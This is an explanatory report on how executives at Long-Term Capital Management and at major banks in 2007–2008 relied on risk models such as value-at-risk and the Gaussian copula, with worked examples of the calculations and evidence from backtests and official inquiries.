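# Executive deference to quantitative models in Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 crisis

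## What were the models, and what does it mean to defer to one?

A risk model in finance combines data on past prices or loan defaults with assumptions about the future to estimate how much an investor could lose. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the main US financial authorities, reported in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that nearly every large trading firm used such models by the late 1990s. Two kinds recur in this report. Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period, such as a 99 percent probability over one day. The Gaussian copula is a formula that banks and rating agencies used to estimate losses on a pool of loans whose borrowers might default together.

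Two episodes damaged the reputation of these models. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American investment fund run by some of the best-known theorists in finance, came within days of default. In 2007 and 2008 some of the world's largest banks lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities that their risk reports had shown as almost riskless. In both cases, senior people had acted on numbers that proved badly wrong. Most retellings understate how hard it is to establish whether they believed those numbers or had even seen them.

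### Borrowing and collateral

LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment pool for wealthy individuals and institutions. US law limits how much a mutual fund may borrow, but in the 1990s it set no such limit for hedge funds, so they could borrow as much as others would lend them.

Leverage is the amount of assets a firm holds for each dollar of its owners' capital. Suppose a fund holds $100 of assets, bought with $4 of its own money and $96 of borrowed money. Its leverage is 25-to-1. If the assets fall by 3 percent, the fund loses $3. The lenders are still owed $96, so the whole loss falls on the owners, whose $4 shrinks to $1. They have lost 75 percent of their money, and losing one more dollar would wipe them out. Leverage has also jumped to 97-to-1, and to get back to 25-to-1 the fund would have to sell $72 of its remaining $97 of assets, probably to buyers who know that it has to sell.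 People borrow because leverage magnifies gains in the same way, so a 3 percent rise would turn the $4 into $7. Most hedge funds used much less leverage than this. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that a large majority of those filing reports held less than $2 of assets per dollar of capital. At 2-to-1, a 3 percent fall costs the owners 6 percent.

A counterparty is the firm on the other side of a loan or a derivative contract (a contract whose value depends on the price of something else). It loses money if its partner fails to pay, so it usually asks for collateral, meaning cash or securities that it may keep or sell after a default. The amount it needs depends on the contract's current value, so the two sides mark their positions to market, which means revaluing them at current market prices, often daily. This stops a borrower from hiding losses, but it also means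 that a highly leveraged fund has to find cash the same day prices move against it. The fund can run out of money within a week even if its bets would have paid off in a year.

### Mortgage securities, tranches and ratings

The losses of 2007 and 2008 began with subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit histories or little money for a down payment. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, US lenders made $600 billion of these loans in 2006, 23.5 percent of all new mortgages. Lenders sold most of them into pools, and investors bought mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the borrowers' monthly payments.

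Banks divided the claims on a pool into classes called tranches, each defined by the band of losses it absorbs. In a $100 million pool, for example, the bottom tranche might absorb the first $5 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $5 million, and the top tranche anything beyond that. If the pool loses $7 million, investors in the bottom tranche lose everything, those in the middle lose $2 million of their $5 million, and those at the top lose nothing. Investors in the bottom tranche earn a higher return because they take losses first.

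A credit rating is a grade that an agency such as Moody's or S&P gives a security for how likely it is to pay in full. AAA is the best grade. BBB is the lowest that still counts as investment grade, and BBB tranches of mortgage securities were hard to sell. Banks responded by using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool other loans or bonds and divide the payments into new tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes how bankers filled CDOs with low-rated mortgage tranches and then obtained AAA ratings for most of the resulting securities. The agencies gave these ratings because they agreed that if one of the pooled securities went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. The super senior tranche was the safest part of a CDO, since it would lose money only after all the others, including the other AAA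 tranches.

An AAA rating on a CDO was the output of a model, so an investor who bought because of the rating was relying on that model's estimate of how defaults would cluster, whether or not anyone had told them.

### The two episodes

John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM in February 1994. The fund bet mainly that gaps between the prices of similar securities would close. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* puts its returns above 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on debt. Investors around the world moved to the safest assets, the gaps widened, and LTCM lost 44 percent of its value that month. On September 23, fourteen banks and brokerage firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund in exchange for 90 percent of it. The Federal Reserve Bank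 of New York brought them together but lent no money. By the end of 1999, LTCM had sold most of its positions and returned the $3.6 billion.

The mortgage losses built up more slowly. *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Kirkpatrick, 2009) recounts that US subprime defaults began to rise in 2006 and that several official bodies, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England, issued warnings around the turn of the year. In April 2007 New Century, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy. Rating agencies soon afterward downgraded large numbers of mortgage securities, according to *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Duca). The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* records that the investment bank Bear Stearns pledged $3.2 billion on June 23 to prop up one of its own hedge funds, and that the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds on August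 9 because it could no longer value their subprime assets.

Banks then began to write down their assets, lowering the recorded value of what they owned and taking the difference as a loss. Citigroup's write-downs began on October 16. Headlines put Merrill Lynch's subprime loss at $5.5 billion on October 5 and $8.4 billion by October 24, according to Credit Writedowns' *Credit Crisis Timeline*. Merrill's chief executive, Stan O'Neal, was gone on October 30 and Citigroup's, Charles Prince, on November 4, according to Benefits Canada. The Swiss bank UBS fared worse than most of its competitors, with about $42.8 billion of write-downs by the middle of 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Bank of America bought Merrill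 Lynch, and the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other investors' losses on CDOs, nearly failed.

### The common account

The usual explanation is that leaders trusted models they did not understand. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave this view official support in 2011, when it concluded that financial firms and rating agencies had embraced mathematical models as reliable predictors of risk, "replacing judgment in too many instances". *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, puts it more dramatically, saying that careless use of one model, the Gaussian copula, "nearly killed Wall Street".

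Not everyone accepts this. A few pages earlier, the same commission had blamed human action and inaction and expressly ruled out "computer models gone haywire". Kirkpatrick, writing for the OECD, attributed many of the failures more to corporate governance than to the models alone, because information about exposures often never reached the board. FX Markets' *Derman* covers a conference talk in which Emanuel Derman, a Columbia professor and head of risk at an investment firm, denied that models were responsible for the crisis, though he thought their users should remember the shortcomings. Derman may have been defending his profession, but it is also tempting to blame a formula instead of the people who chose to use it. mathbabe's *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012) complains that too few commentators ask who gets blamed when a model fails, or what pressures its builders work under.

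The common account combines several claims that need to be tested. It implies that the leaders knew of the models' output and believed it, that they lacked the training to judge it, and that with better training they would have acted differently. LTCM is an awkward case for this account because two Nobel laureates helped to lead it.

It also matters who "the leaders" are. A bank's model builders, known as quants, know a model's assumptions best but usually have little say over how much the bank bets on it. Traders use the output to set prices and offset their risks, and their bonuses depend on the profit it shows. Risk managers use models to decide whether a trade fits within the bank's limits. Before the crisis this check was often weak. The Risk.net article describes banks with a handful of people to approve models, and traders who often controlled the models they used. The chief executive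 typically sees a summary of the risk managers' work, and the directors see a summary of that. Lenders know what the borrower chooses to tell them. Regulators are supposed to be independent, but their rules on how much capital a bank must hold drew on the bank's own VaR model, so securities that looked safe in the model needed little capital behind them.

LTCM lacked most of these layers. The partners ran the fund and used its internal models to decide for themselves how much risk was safe. It is hard to see how an explanation based on executives who could not understand their own quants could apply to these partners, though it might apply to a bank with tens of thousands of employees and may still apply to the banks that lent to LTCM.

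### Four ways to rely on a model

Deference means acting on a model's output without independent grounds for judging whether it is right. Such grounds might be a record of how the model's past estimates turned out, a second estimate by a different method, or a look at the actual loans. A director can get them without mathematical training, for example by ordering someone to check a sample of mortgages. A theorist who can derive the formula may still have no evidence that its inputs are any good. Deference is not always a mistake, because executives at a large bank cannot check everything and routinely act on figures that other people have produced.

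In the simplest case, an executive sees the model's output and believes it. The best evidence of belief is that the executive acts in ways that would be foolish otherwise. LTCM's partners kept large stakes in their own fund and lost heavily on them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the managers responsible at UBS kept adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher risk limits to hold more. This evidence is weaker where bonuses are involved, because a trader whose pay depends on this year's profit may want the position whatever he thinks it will be worth in five years.

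Other people never look at the model but trust someone or something that relies on it. Michael Lamont, a former co-head of Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the US inquiry that it was not his job to decide whether the rating agencies' models had the right assumptions. LTCM's lenders accepted very little information about its risks, partly because of the partners' stature and record and partly because the lenders wanted the business. One could identify this kind of trust by looking at what the person asked for before agreeing, and at whether a less famous borrower or a lower-rated security with similar risks would have faced harder questions.

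An executive can also defer to a model without having any view of a position, because the risk report contains no warning about it and so nobody asks. UBS treated its super senior tranches as adding nothing to VaR, and they dropped out of its main internal risk reports. In such cases the model affects what people see. Fairly decisive evidence would show which reports went to whom, what they contained, and whether anyone asked for the total holdings before offsetting trades were subtracted.

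Finally, someone can use a model as cover, citing its output to justify a decision or avoid blame for one, whether or not he believes it. The US inquiry described something like this when it wrote that "risk management became risk justification". If he has good reason to think the output is wrong, he is not deferring to the model, though from outside he looks like a colleague who is. The signs would be that he doubted the model privately while using it officially, or that he made the decision first and then chose a model to fit it. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports the first of these signs among quants in investment banks. Several thought the Gaussian copula was badly flawed but used it anyway, because accountants and risk controllers accepted valuations from the market's standard model, and traders' bonuses depended on those valuations.

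These cases can coexist inside one bank, even over a single estimate. A quant may doubt the estimate but submit it anyway, a risk manager may believe it, and the chief executive may never hear of it because it was too small to appear in the summary.

Testimony from after the losses is a poor guide to which case applies, because quants then have good reason to recall having had doubts, and executives accused of recklessness have good reason to recall sincere faith in the numbers. Claiming such faith is itself a way to use the model as cover. Evidence from before the losses deserves more weight. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 29 quants, but only eight before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of the opinions were negative. The sample is small and covers people who built and ran the models rather than executives. For executives, the closest equivalent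 is what they wrote and read at the time. At UBS, internal reports to senior management stayed optimistic until the middle of 2007.

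## What does value-at-risk tell an executive, and what does it leave out?

When Dennis Weatherstone became chairman of JPMorgan, he could not tell how much risk the bank as a whole was taking, even though he had once run its foreign-exchange trading desk and his colleagues regarded him as an expert on risk. Each desk measured risk in its own way, and nobody could say whether the risks in the stock portfolio offset those in the bond portfolio or made them worse. *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009) recounts how a team under Till Guldimann spent about seven years on the problem and settled on a single dollar figure, a one-day VaR at 95 percent probability. By the early 1990s, Weatherstone was getting a report at 4:15 every afternoon that showed each desk's estimated profit or loss beside its risk and gave a total for the firm.

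Many of the bank's traders and executives doubted that anyone could put such a number on risk, and they came to rely on it only after the estimates had held up quarter after quarter. Weatherstone knew what the number left out. RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a practical guide from the firm that grew out of Guldimann's team, repeats a remark attributed to him: "I pay my risk managers good salaries to look after the remaining 5%." He used the model every day but did not simply defer to it, because he could weigh it against his own trading experience and the work of his risk managers.

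JPMorgan made the method freely available in October 1994, publishing a fifty-page technical document and data on the volatility of roughly twenty markets and the correlations between them, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001). Regulators soon adopted VaR. Tran (2017), in *Value-at-Risk estimates*, a doctoral thesis on large banks' VaR figures, treats 1996 as the most important year, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, began to accept banks' own VaR models in its capital rules. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered public companies to disclose figures on their derivatives, and the major banks complied by publishing VaR.

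RiskMetrics became a separate company in September 1998, the month LTCM was rescued. LTCM had also used VaR, but other firms blamed its collapse on human failure, and RiskMetrics grew from about a dozen risk-management clients to more than 600. Weatherstone had wanted the VaR figure for his own use, but it now also went to directors, shareholders and regulators, few of whom had ever run a trading desk.

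### How banks calculate it

VaR is a quantile of the distribution of possible losses. A one-day 99 percent VaR is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding by the next day. The figure means little without its time horizon and confidence level. JPMorgan's highest daily VaR in 1998 was $55 million at 95 percent confidence, and RiskMetrics Group converted this to about $78 million at the 99 percent level that regulators use.

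Banks have three main ways to compute it. The quickest is the variance-covariance method, which needs only the standard deviation of each position's returns (a measure of how widely they usually vary) and the correlations between positions. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of securities in two equal blocks. Each block has a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, or $50 million, and the correlation between them is 0.28. The standard deviation of the whole, in millions of dollars, is then

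√(50² + 50² + 2 × 0.28 × 50 × 50) = 80,

or 0.8 percent of $10 billion. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, only 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average. The one-day 99 percent VaR is therefore 2.326 × $80 million, or about $186 million. To get a ten-day figure, banks often multiply by the square root of ten, which gives about $588 million.

Every step here depends on an assumption. The $80 million standard deviation assumes that the two blocks will keep behaving as they did in the past. If a panic drives them down together and the correlation rises to 1, the standard deviation becomes $100 million and the VaR $233 million, even though the bank hasn't traded. The multiplier of 2.326 depends on the bell curve. The square root of ten depends on each day's price move being independent of the last, so that gains and losses partly cancel out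 over the ten days. If every day repeated the first, the right multiplier would be ten and the ten-day VaR would be $1.86 billion. The calculation also assumes that the portfolio stays the same for the whole period. RiskMetrics Group reported that the US Federal Reserve discouraged the square-root shortcut, and that JPMorgan had responded by measuring ten-day price changes directly.

Historical simulation estimates VaR from past market moves instead of assuming a bell curve. The bank works out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each day of some past period. Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk at Salomon Brothers, explained the method to a US House committee with an example of 250 trading days, in which the 25th worst day gives the VaR at the 10 percent level (Bookstaber 2009, *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*). At the 1 percent level, the cut-off falls between the second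 and third worst days, so the estimate depends on a couple of bad days in the past year. Historical simulation was still the most common method at large banks, and six of the seven in Tran's sample used it.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random market scenarios, revalues the portfolio in each, and finds the loss that only 1 percent of the scenarios exceed. The method suits options, whose value does not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset, and it allows for extreme moves if the modeller builds them in. But the modeller has to choose the distribution and usually fits it to past prices. All three methods therefore assume that the future will resemble the past, and RiskMetrics Group told its clients that this left them vulnerable to sudden changes in how markets behave.

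### Losses beyond the cut-off

A VaR of $186 million means that the bank should expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but it doesn't indicate how much more. In *An Overview of Value at Risk*, Duffie and Pan examined daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1986 to mid-1996. The worst 1 percent of days began at 2.49 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution they would begin at 2.33, so a VaR based on that distribution would have been nearly right. But the same period included October 19, 1987, when US share prices fell by more than 20 percent, or about 20 standard deviations. A bank could have estimated its 99 percent VaR quite accurately without knowing that such a day was possible.

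The problem is clearest with bonds that rarely default. Suppose a bond has a 0.7 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Because that chance is below 1 percent, the bond's 99 percent VaR is zero. With two such bonds whose defaults are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4 percent. That is above 1 percent, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though each bond has a VaR of zero. A trader who has to keep VaR low could get back to zero by selling one bond and buying more of the other, which concentrates the risk.

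Expected shortfall avoids this result. It is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases, here the worst 1 percent. For one bond, that 1 percent consists of a 0.7 percent chance of losing 100 and a 0.3 percent chance of losing nothing, so the average is 70. For two independent bonds, it consists of a 0.0049 percent chance of losing 200, with losses of 100 making up the rest, so the average is about 100.5.

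| Holding | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.7% | 0 | 70 |
| Two units of the same bond | 0.7% | 0 | 140 |
| Two independent bonds | 1.4% | 100 | 100.5 |

By this measure the two independent bonds are safer than two units of the same one, as common sense suggests. Bank regulators have since moved toward expected shortfall, but it needs a good estimate of the rarest losses, which have the least data. Assuming a bell curve, the $10 billion portfolio has an expected shortfall of about $213 million, only $27 million more than its VaR. Both figures are wrong if that assumption is wrong. Two Federal Reserve economists, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before*, estimated expected shortfall from large banks' past trading results and found that the estimates were too low during the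 financial crisis.

Guldimann told Nocera that the big problem with VaR was how easily people could game it. Once banks began rewarding managers for low-risk profits, the managers loaded up on positions that usually earned a little and very occasionally lost a great deal. For example, they sold credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. The bank collected a steady premium, and a payout was so unlikely that it fell within the 1 percent of cases that VaR ignores. Owning a super senior tranche produces much the same pattern of gains and losses.

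### Illiquid markets, missing positions and calm years

VaR also assumes that a bank can exit its positions within the chosen horizon, as IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to market risk regulation, points out. In a crisis it often cannot. Bookstaber described the usual sequence. A shock lowers prices in a market full of highly leveraged investors, whose forced sales lower prices further. When they can no longer sell what they want to, they sell something else, and the trouble spreads to markets with no economic connection to the first. When the silver price collapsed in 1980, the Hunt family, who had bet heavily on silver, sold cattle to meet demands for cash, and for a time the two markets moved together. No model based on past prices could have predicted that. A bank would have needed to know what other investors owned and how much they had borrowed, information that only a regulator could collect.

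A value-at-risk figure leaves out the risk of any position missing from the calculation, however good the formula is. According to Bookstaber, large institutions commonly omitted some positions because they held them off the balance sheet, had not yet modelled them properly, or had only just begun to trade them. Some banks omitted CDOs for all three reasons, and few people worried, because the securities were rated AAA.

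The choice of past data matters as much. Nocera reports that VaR models generally used about two years of history, which in early 2007 covered the top of the housing boom. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the models had drawn on two decades of "euphoria" and that banks would have held much more capital if the data had included periods of stress. Using a longer history does not fully solve the problem. Bookstaber gave the example of two assets that moved closely together for half of the sample and in opposite directions for the other half. Their average correlation is close to zero, so they look like a good way to diversify, although they never moved independently.

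### The record before and during the crisis

A bank can check its VaR by backtesting, or comparing past estimates with actual results. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. At 99 percent confidence, a bank should have about one exception in every hundred trading days, or two or three a year, scattered at random. A bank with too many exceptions is underestimating its risk, and one with too few is overestimating it. If exceptions cluster, the model is reacting too slowly to changes in the market.

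O'Brien and Szerszen obtained daily figures from five large US banks, mostly starting in the early 2000s. Until June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR, and the banks' average VaR was roughly twice what it should have been. From then on, losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7 and 4 percent of days at three of the banks, 5 percent at the fourth, and 10 percent at the fifth. Over the whole period, the rate at four of the five did not differ significantly from the intended 1 percent, even though almost all of these losses came during the crisis. The banks took months to raise their estimates. In *The risk of value-at-risk*, a survey for Risk magazine, Campbell found that reported VaR at leading banks rose most steeply in the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed.

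The pattern also appeared outside the United States. In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran (2023) tested the daily VaR estimates of seven large international banks and found that the banks systematically overstated VaR before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some continued to overstate it, while others had far too many exceptions. The lead author's 2017 thesis gives exception counts for seven banks. Before June 2007, they should have had about 88 exceptions in total but had 11. Over the next two years, each should have had about five. Deutsche Bank had 31 and Société Générale had 35, but Intesa Sanpaolo, Scotiabank and Banco Santander each had three or fewer.

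A model's past record could mislead executives who checked it before trusting the model. In Tran's data, Royal Bank of Canada had no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) in the 1,604 trading days up to May 2007. If its VaR had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that would have been about one in ten million. A director who asked for the backtest in the spring of 2007 would reasonably have concluded that the bank was being too cautious. Over the next two years, the bank had 17 exceptions, and its worst daily loss was about 14 times its average VaR for the period.

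The estimates ran so high in good times partly because of how banks tested them. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that most banks compared VaR with profits that included fees, commissions and gains from trading within the day. VaR covers only changes in the value of positions, so the extra income hid some losses that would have counted as exceptions. Tran adds that the Basel rules penalized a bank for too many exceptions and never for too few, so a bank had reason to report a high figure to avoid embarrassing exceptions.

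Tran and Tran blame the banks' choice of models, because simple GARCH-type models, which raise the estimate quickly after large price moves, did much better on the same data. This is partly right, and O’Brien and Szerszen also found that such models had fewer exceptions in the crisis, with no clustering. But they applied the models to each bank's total trading profit. Models used this way cannot show which positions the risk comes from, so a chief executive might have received a better warning and still not known what to sell.

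### Why directors found it hard to argue with

Nocera describes boards that heard a VaR figure once or twice a year and thought it sounded good. Wood's *A return to nuts and bolts* quotes Carl-Johan Granvik, chief risk officer of the Nordic bank Nordea, who said in 2008 that senior executives and directors found it tough to debate a VaR number or to understand how reliable it was. A director who thinks $186 million sounds low has no rival estimate to offer, and has to object to something in particular, such as the correlation of 0.28 or the years in the sample. At a large bank the calculation may involve several thousand such inputs, and only the people presenting the figure know them.

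VaR can also change sharply while the positions stay the same. In May 2012 JPMorgan restated the first-quarter VaR of one of its units from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012). The bank had decided that its new model was inadequate and returned to an older one. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* criticized JPMorgan for not mentioning the new model when it first announced the quarter's results. Anyone who saw only the $67 million figure could not have known that another of the bank's models would have given almost twice as much.

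Granvik said banks should first have asked how much they had in US subprime mortgages altogether, and then whether they wanted that much, regardless of the models' results. A director can discuss that without knowing any statistics. But a total counts a billion dollars of government bonds the same as a billion dollars of subprime loans. Bookstaber favoured limits on total leverage but saw a similar problem, that they can tempt a bank to fill its allowance with the riskiest assets it can find.

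### The case for a common measure

VaR's defenders mostly accept these criticisms but argue that the alternative was worse. Guldimann recalled that in his early years as a risk manager, when a trader reached his limit and wanted more money, Guldimann could only ask around about whether the trader was any good. VaR let him compare what traders earned with the risk they had taken. He could also add up the risks of a bond desk and a currency desk, which earlier measures did not allow. Nocera describes a dinner at which Bookstaber complained about VaR for half an hour, then admitted that he would use it if forced to measure his own firm's risk.

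Duffie and Pan called VaR "merely a benchmark for relative judgements", such as the risk of one desk compared with another, and thought it too narrow to determine how much capital a bank needs. A bank should expect its losses to exceed even an accurate two-week 99 percent VaR about once every four years, which is far too often for a loss that might close it. The crisis data support their distinction. At three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, a higher VaR still went with larger swings in profit or loss the next day, even though the estimates were much too low. VaR tracked changes in risk fairly well, but the Basel rules used it to estimate how much a bank could lose, which it did badly.

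Some defenders go further and say executives paid VaR too little attention. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, told Wood that by early 2006 the models already indicated a need for much more capital, which banks could then have raised cheaply, but "people just didn't trust the models". Brown was speaking after the losses and had his profession to defend. The backtests also fit his account poorly, since most banks' trading losses in 2006 stayed well within their VaR. Bookstaber had a stronger argument for doubting that VaR was the main problem. Banks' business was to package and sell mortgage securities, and anyone could see without a model that their unsold stock had grown from a few billion dollars to thirty or forty billion.

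## Did models ruin Long-Term Capital Management?

LTCM's partners used pricing models to help them find similar securities whose prices had drifted apart, and a risk model to estimate how much the whole fund could lose before those prices came back together. The risk model did much worse than the pricing models, and the partners' decisions made its errors more costly.

### How a convergence trade works

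In 1994 the partners noticed that US Treasury bonds with 29½ years left to run were cheap compared with new 30-year bonds. The US government backed both, so they were equally safe, but investors pay a little extra for the newest bond because it is the easiest to buy and sell. That premium disappears as the bond ages and the Treasury issues another one.

*How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the trade. LTCM bought $2 billion of the older bonds and sold short $2 billion of the newer ones, which it borrowed and planned to buy back later and return. A rise in interest rates would lower the prices of both bonds by about the same amount, so the gain on the newer bonds would cancel the loss on the older ones. LTCM would make money if the gap between the two prices narrowed and lose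 money if it widened. Six months later it took a $25 million profit.

The $25 million is only 1.25 percent of $2 billion. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed LTCM's partners and some of their rivals, notes in *Arbitrage* (2006) that the yields on the two kinds of bond seldom differed by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. At 1994 interest rates, a tenth of a point in yield changes the price of a 30-year bond by roughly 1.2 percent, so even a perfect bet could not earn much more than about $24 million, a return for which few investors would pay LTCM's fees.

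LTCM therefore borrowed nearly all the money. It mainly used repo, in which a trader borrows money to buy a security and pledges that security as collateral. The fund put up only $12 million of its own for the Treasury trade, so the profit was about twice what it had put in. But if the gap had first widened by another twentieth of a percentage point, LTCM would have lost about $12 million, all the capital behind the trade, and would have had to find more cash or sell at a loss. Kolman (2007), in *LTCM Speaks*, an article written soon after the rescue, repeats a comment by an LTCM strategist, Ayman Hindy: "The models tell you where things will be in five years." The models did not predict what would happen before then.

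Other trades applied the same idea. The companies Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of a single oil group 60:40, yet Royal Dutch shares traded about 8 percent above the price this split implied, so LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short. It also sold five-year options on stock indexes, at prices that made sense only if share prices would swing far more than they had in recent years. And it bet heavily on swap spreads. An interest-rate swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones, and the swap spread is the gap between the swap's fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond.

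### The decision to return $2.7 billion

The returns of more than 40 percent ended after 1996. Other firms had moved into the same trades, the price gaps had shrunk, and investors earned 17.1 percent after fees in 1997. At the end of that year the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors, leaving $4.8 billion in the fund. Siconolfi and colleagues report that the partners worried about how it would look to collect large fees when they had few good opportunities. The partners were also increasing their own stakes.

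According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, LTCM apparently kept its positions as large as before. Returning the $2.7 billion therefore raised its leverage by more than half. At the end of August 1998, the fund held over $125 billion of assets, more than 25 times its January capital. By then losses had cut its capital to $2.3 billion, so its actual leverage was about 54-to-1. With the same positions and the $2.7 billion still in the fund, leverage would have been 25-to-1.

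The partners did not consider 25-to-1 leverage reckless. MacKenzie points out that the five biggest investment banks averaged 27-to-1 at the end of 1998. This comparison makes LTCM look a little safer than it was, because a bank has other income to draw on when its traders lose money, and the official inquiry thought LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a large dealer's trading portfolio.

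### From June to the rescue

The fund lost 16 percent in May and June. On July 7, Salomon Brothers, where Meriwether had built his group of traders, announced that it was closing its US arbitrage desk. It sold the desk's positions quickly, and many of them resembled LTCM's.

The partners responded by reducing risk. In early 1998 they had sized the portfolio so that the standard deviation of its daily profit or loss, as estimated by the model, was about $45 million. They now aimed for $34 million. But they sold the positions with the lowest expected profits, which were mostly the easiest to sell. The model's risk estimate fell as they wanted because it didn't include how hard the remaining positions would be to sell. Kolman, who pieced together what the partners told private audiences after the rescue, reports that the actual swings soon reached $100 million a day or more.

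LTCM had little money in Russia when the government defaulted on August 17. But banks and funds that lost money there sold other holdings to raise cash, and investors moved into the safest bonds. On the morning of August 21, swap spreads, which had never moved by more than two or three hundredths of a percentage point in two days, moved by 21 hundredths. LTCM lost $550 million that day, including about $150 million on a takeover that fell through, and $1.8 billion over the whole of August.

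LTCM could have survived even this. By MacKenzie's account, it still had about $4 billion of working capital, including a largely unused credit line, and needed only $2.1 billion of it to finance its positions. But it then faced something like a bank run. On September 2, Meriwether faxed investors the August results and asked for more money, and within minutes the letter was on the internet. Counterparties expected a default and wanted as much collateral as possible before it came. Since hardly anyone was trading, they could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they chose ones that made LTCM owe them more. This cost the fund around $1 billion on its index options alone, about half of its September losses.

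On September 23, Meriwether turned down an offer from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett, saying he could not get his investors' consent in time. The fourteen firms agreed on their $3.6 billion rescue the same day, which left the previous owners with about $400 million. The partners' own stakes, worth $1.6 billion early in the year, had fallen to $30 million by November.

### A loss of almost nine standard deviations

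The square-root rule that banks use for ten-day VaR, which treats each day as independent, also turns the partners' daily figure of $45 million into a monthly one. For a month of 21 trading days, in millions of dollars,

45 × √21 = 206.

The fund lost $1.8 billion in August 1998, about 8.7 times its monthly standard deviation of $206 million. If monthly results followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in several million times the age of the universe.

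The partners had made similar calculations themselves. According to Kolman, one of their estimates of the wait for a 50 percent loss was 10³⁰ days. A more cautious method gave 10⁹ days, or about four million years of trading. The fund lost that much in less than five years, so both estimates were useless as measures of its safety. Changing the statistical method also changed the answer by a factor of 10²¹, which was another reason not to rely on either figure.

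Two errors together can explain the size of the August loss, but neither can alone. One was underestimating the daily swings, and the other was treating the days as independent. If the daily standard deviation was really $100 million but the days were independent, the monthly standard deviation would be $458 million, and the August loss would still be a once-in-2,000-years event. If the daily figure of $45 million was right but LTCM had lost that amount on each of the 21 days, the total would have been $945 million, about half of what it lost. With both errors corrected, eighteen days of $100 million losses come to $1.8 billion. The kind of forced selling that Bookstaber described can produce a run of losses like this.

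The $45 million was also a careful estimate. Past data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between LTCM's positions, but MacKenzie reports that the partners assumed about 0.3 to be safe. They also raised the standard deviation of the US swap spread from the 12 hundredths of a point they had observed to 15 hundredths. With these margins, the fund's estimated yearly volatility was 14.5 percent of its capital, while the actual figure before the crisis was only 11 percent. A daily $45 million works out to about 15 percent of $4.8 billion over a year, so it probably already included the safety margin.

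In the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7. A simplified example gives an idea of how much this mattered. For thirteen equally risky positions, the number of major ones LTCM had in August, the standard deviation of the total is proportional to

√(13 + 13 × 12 × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between each pair. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 raises it by 43 percent, which would turn $45 million into $64 million. That falls well short of the swings the fund actually had, so the individual positions must also have become much more volatile. A better guess about correlations would have helped, but it would not have saved the model.

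### Why the positions fell together

The official explanation is that LTCM was "not very well diversified as to strategy", although it traded all over the world. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that most of its trades depended on the premiums investors charged for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets returning to normal. Instead, these premiums rose everywhere at once, and markets became so illiquid that the fund could not get out of its positions. The losses fit this diagnosis, since swap spreads and index options accounted for about two-thirds of them.

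The finance professor Philippe Jorion (2000) argues in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* that the fund relied on too short a history, concentrated its risks, and used the same estimates of volatility and correlation both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. The last problem can arise even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten trades all have a true standard deviation of $10 million, but a few years of data produce estimates ranging from $7 million to $13 million. A fund seeking the most profit for a given risk will favour the trades estimated at $7 million. If it then uses the same estimates to measure its risk, it will understate the risk of those trades by 30 percent.

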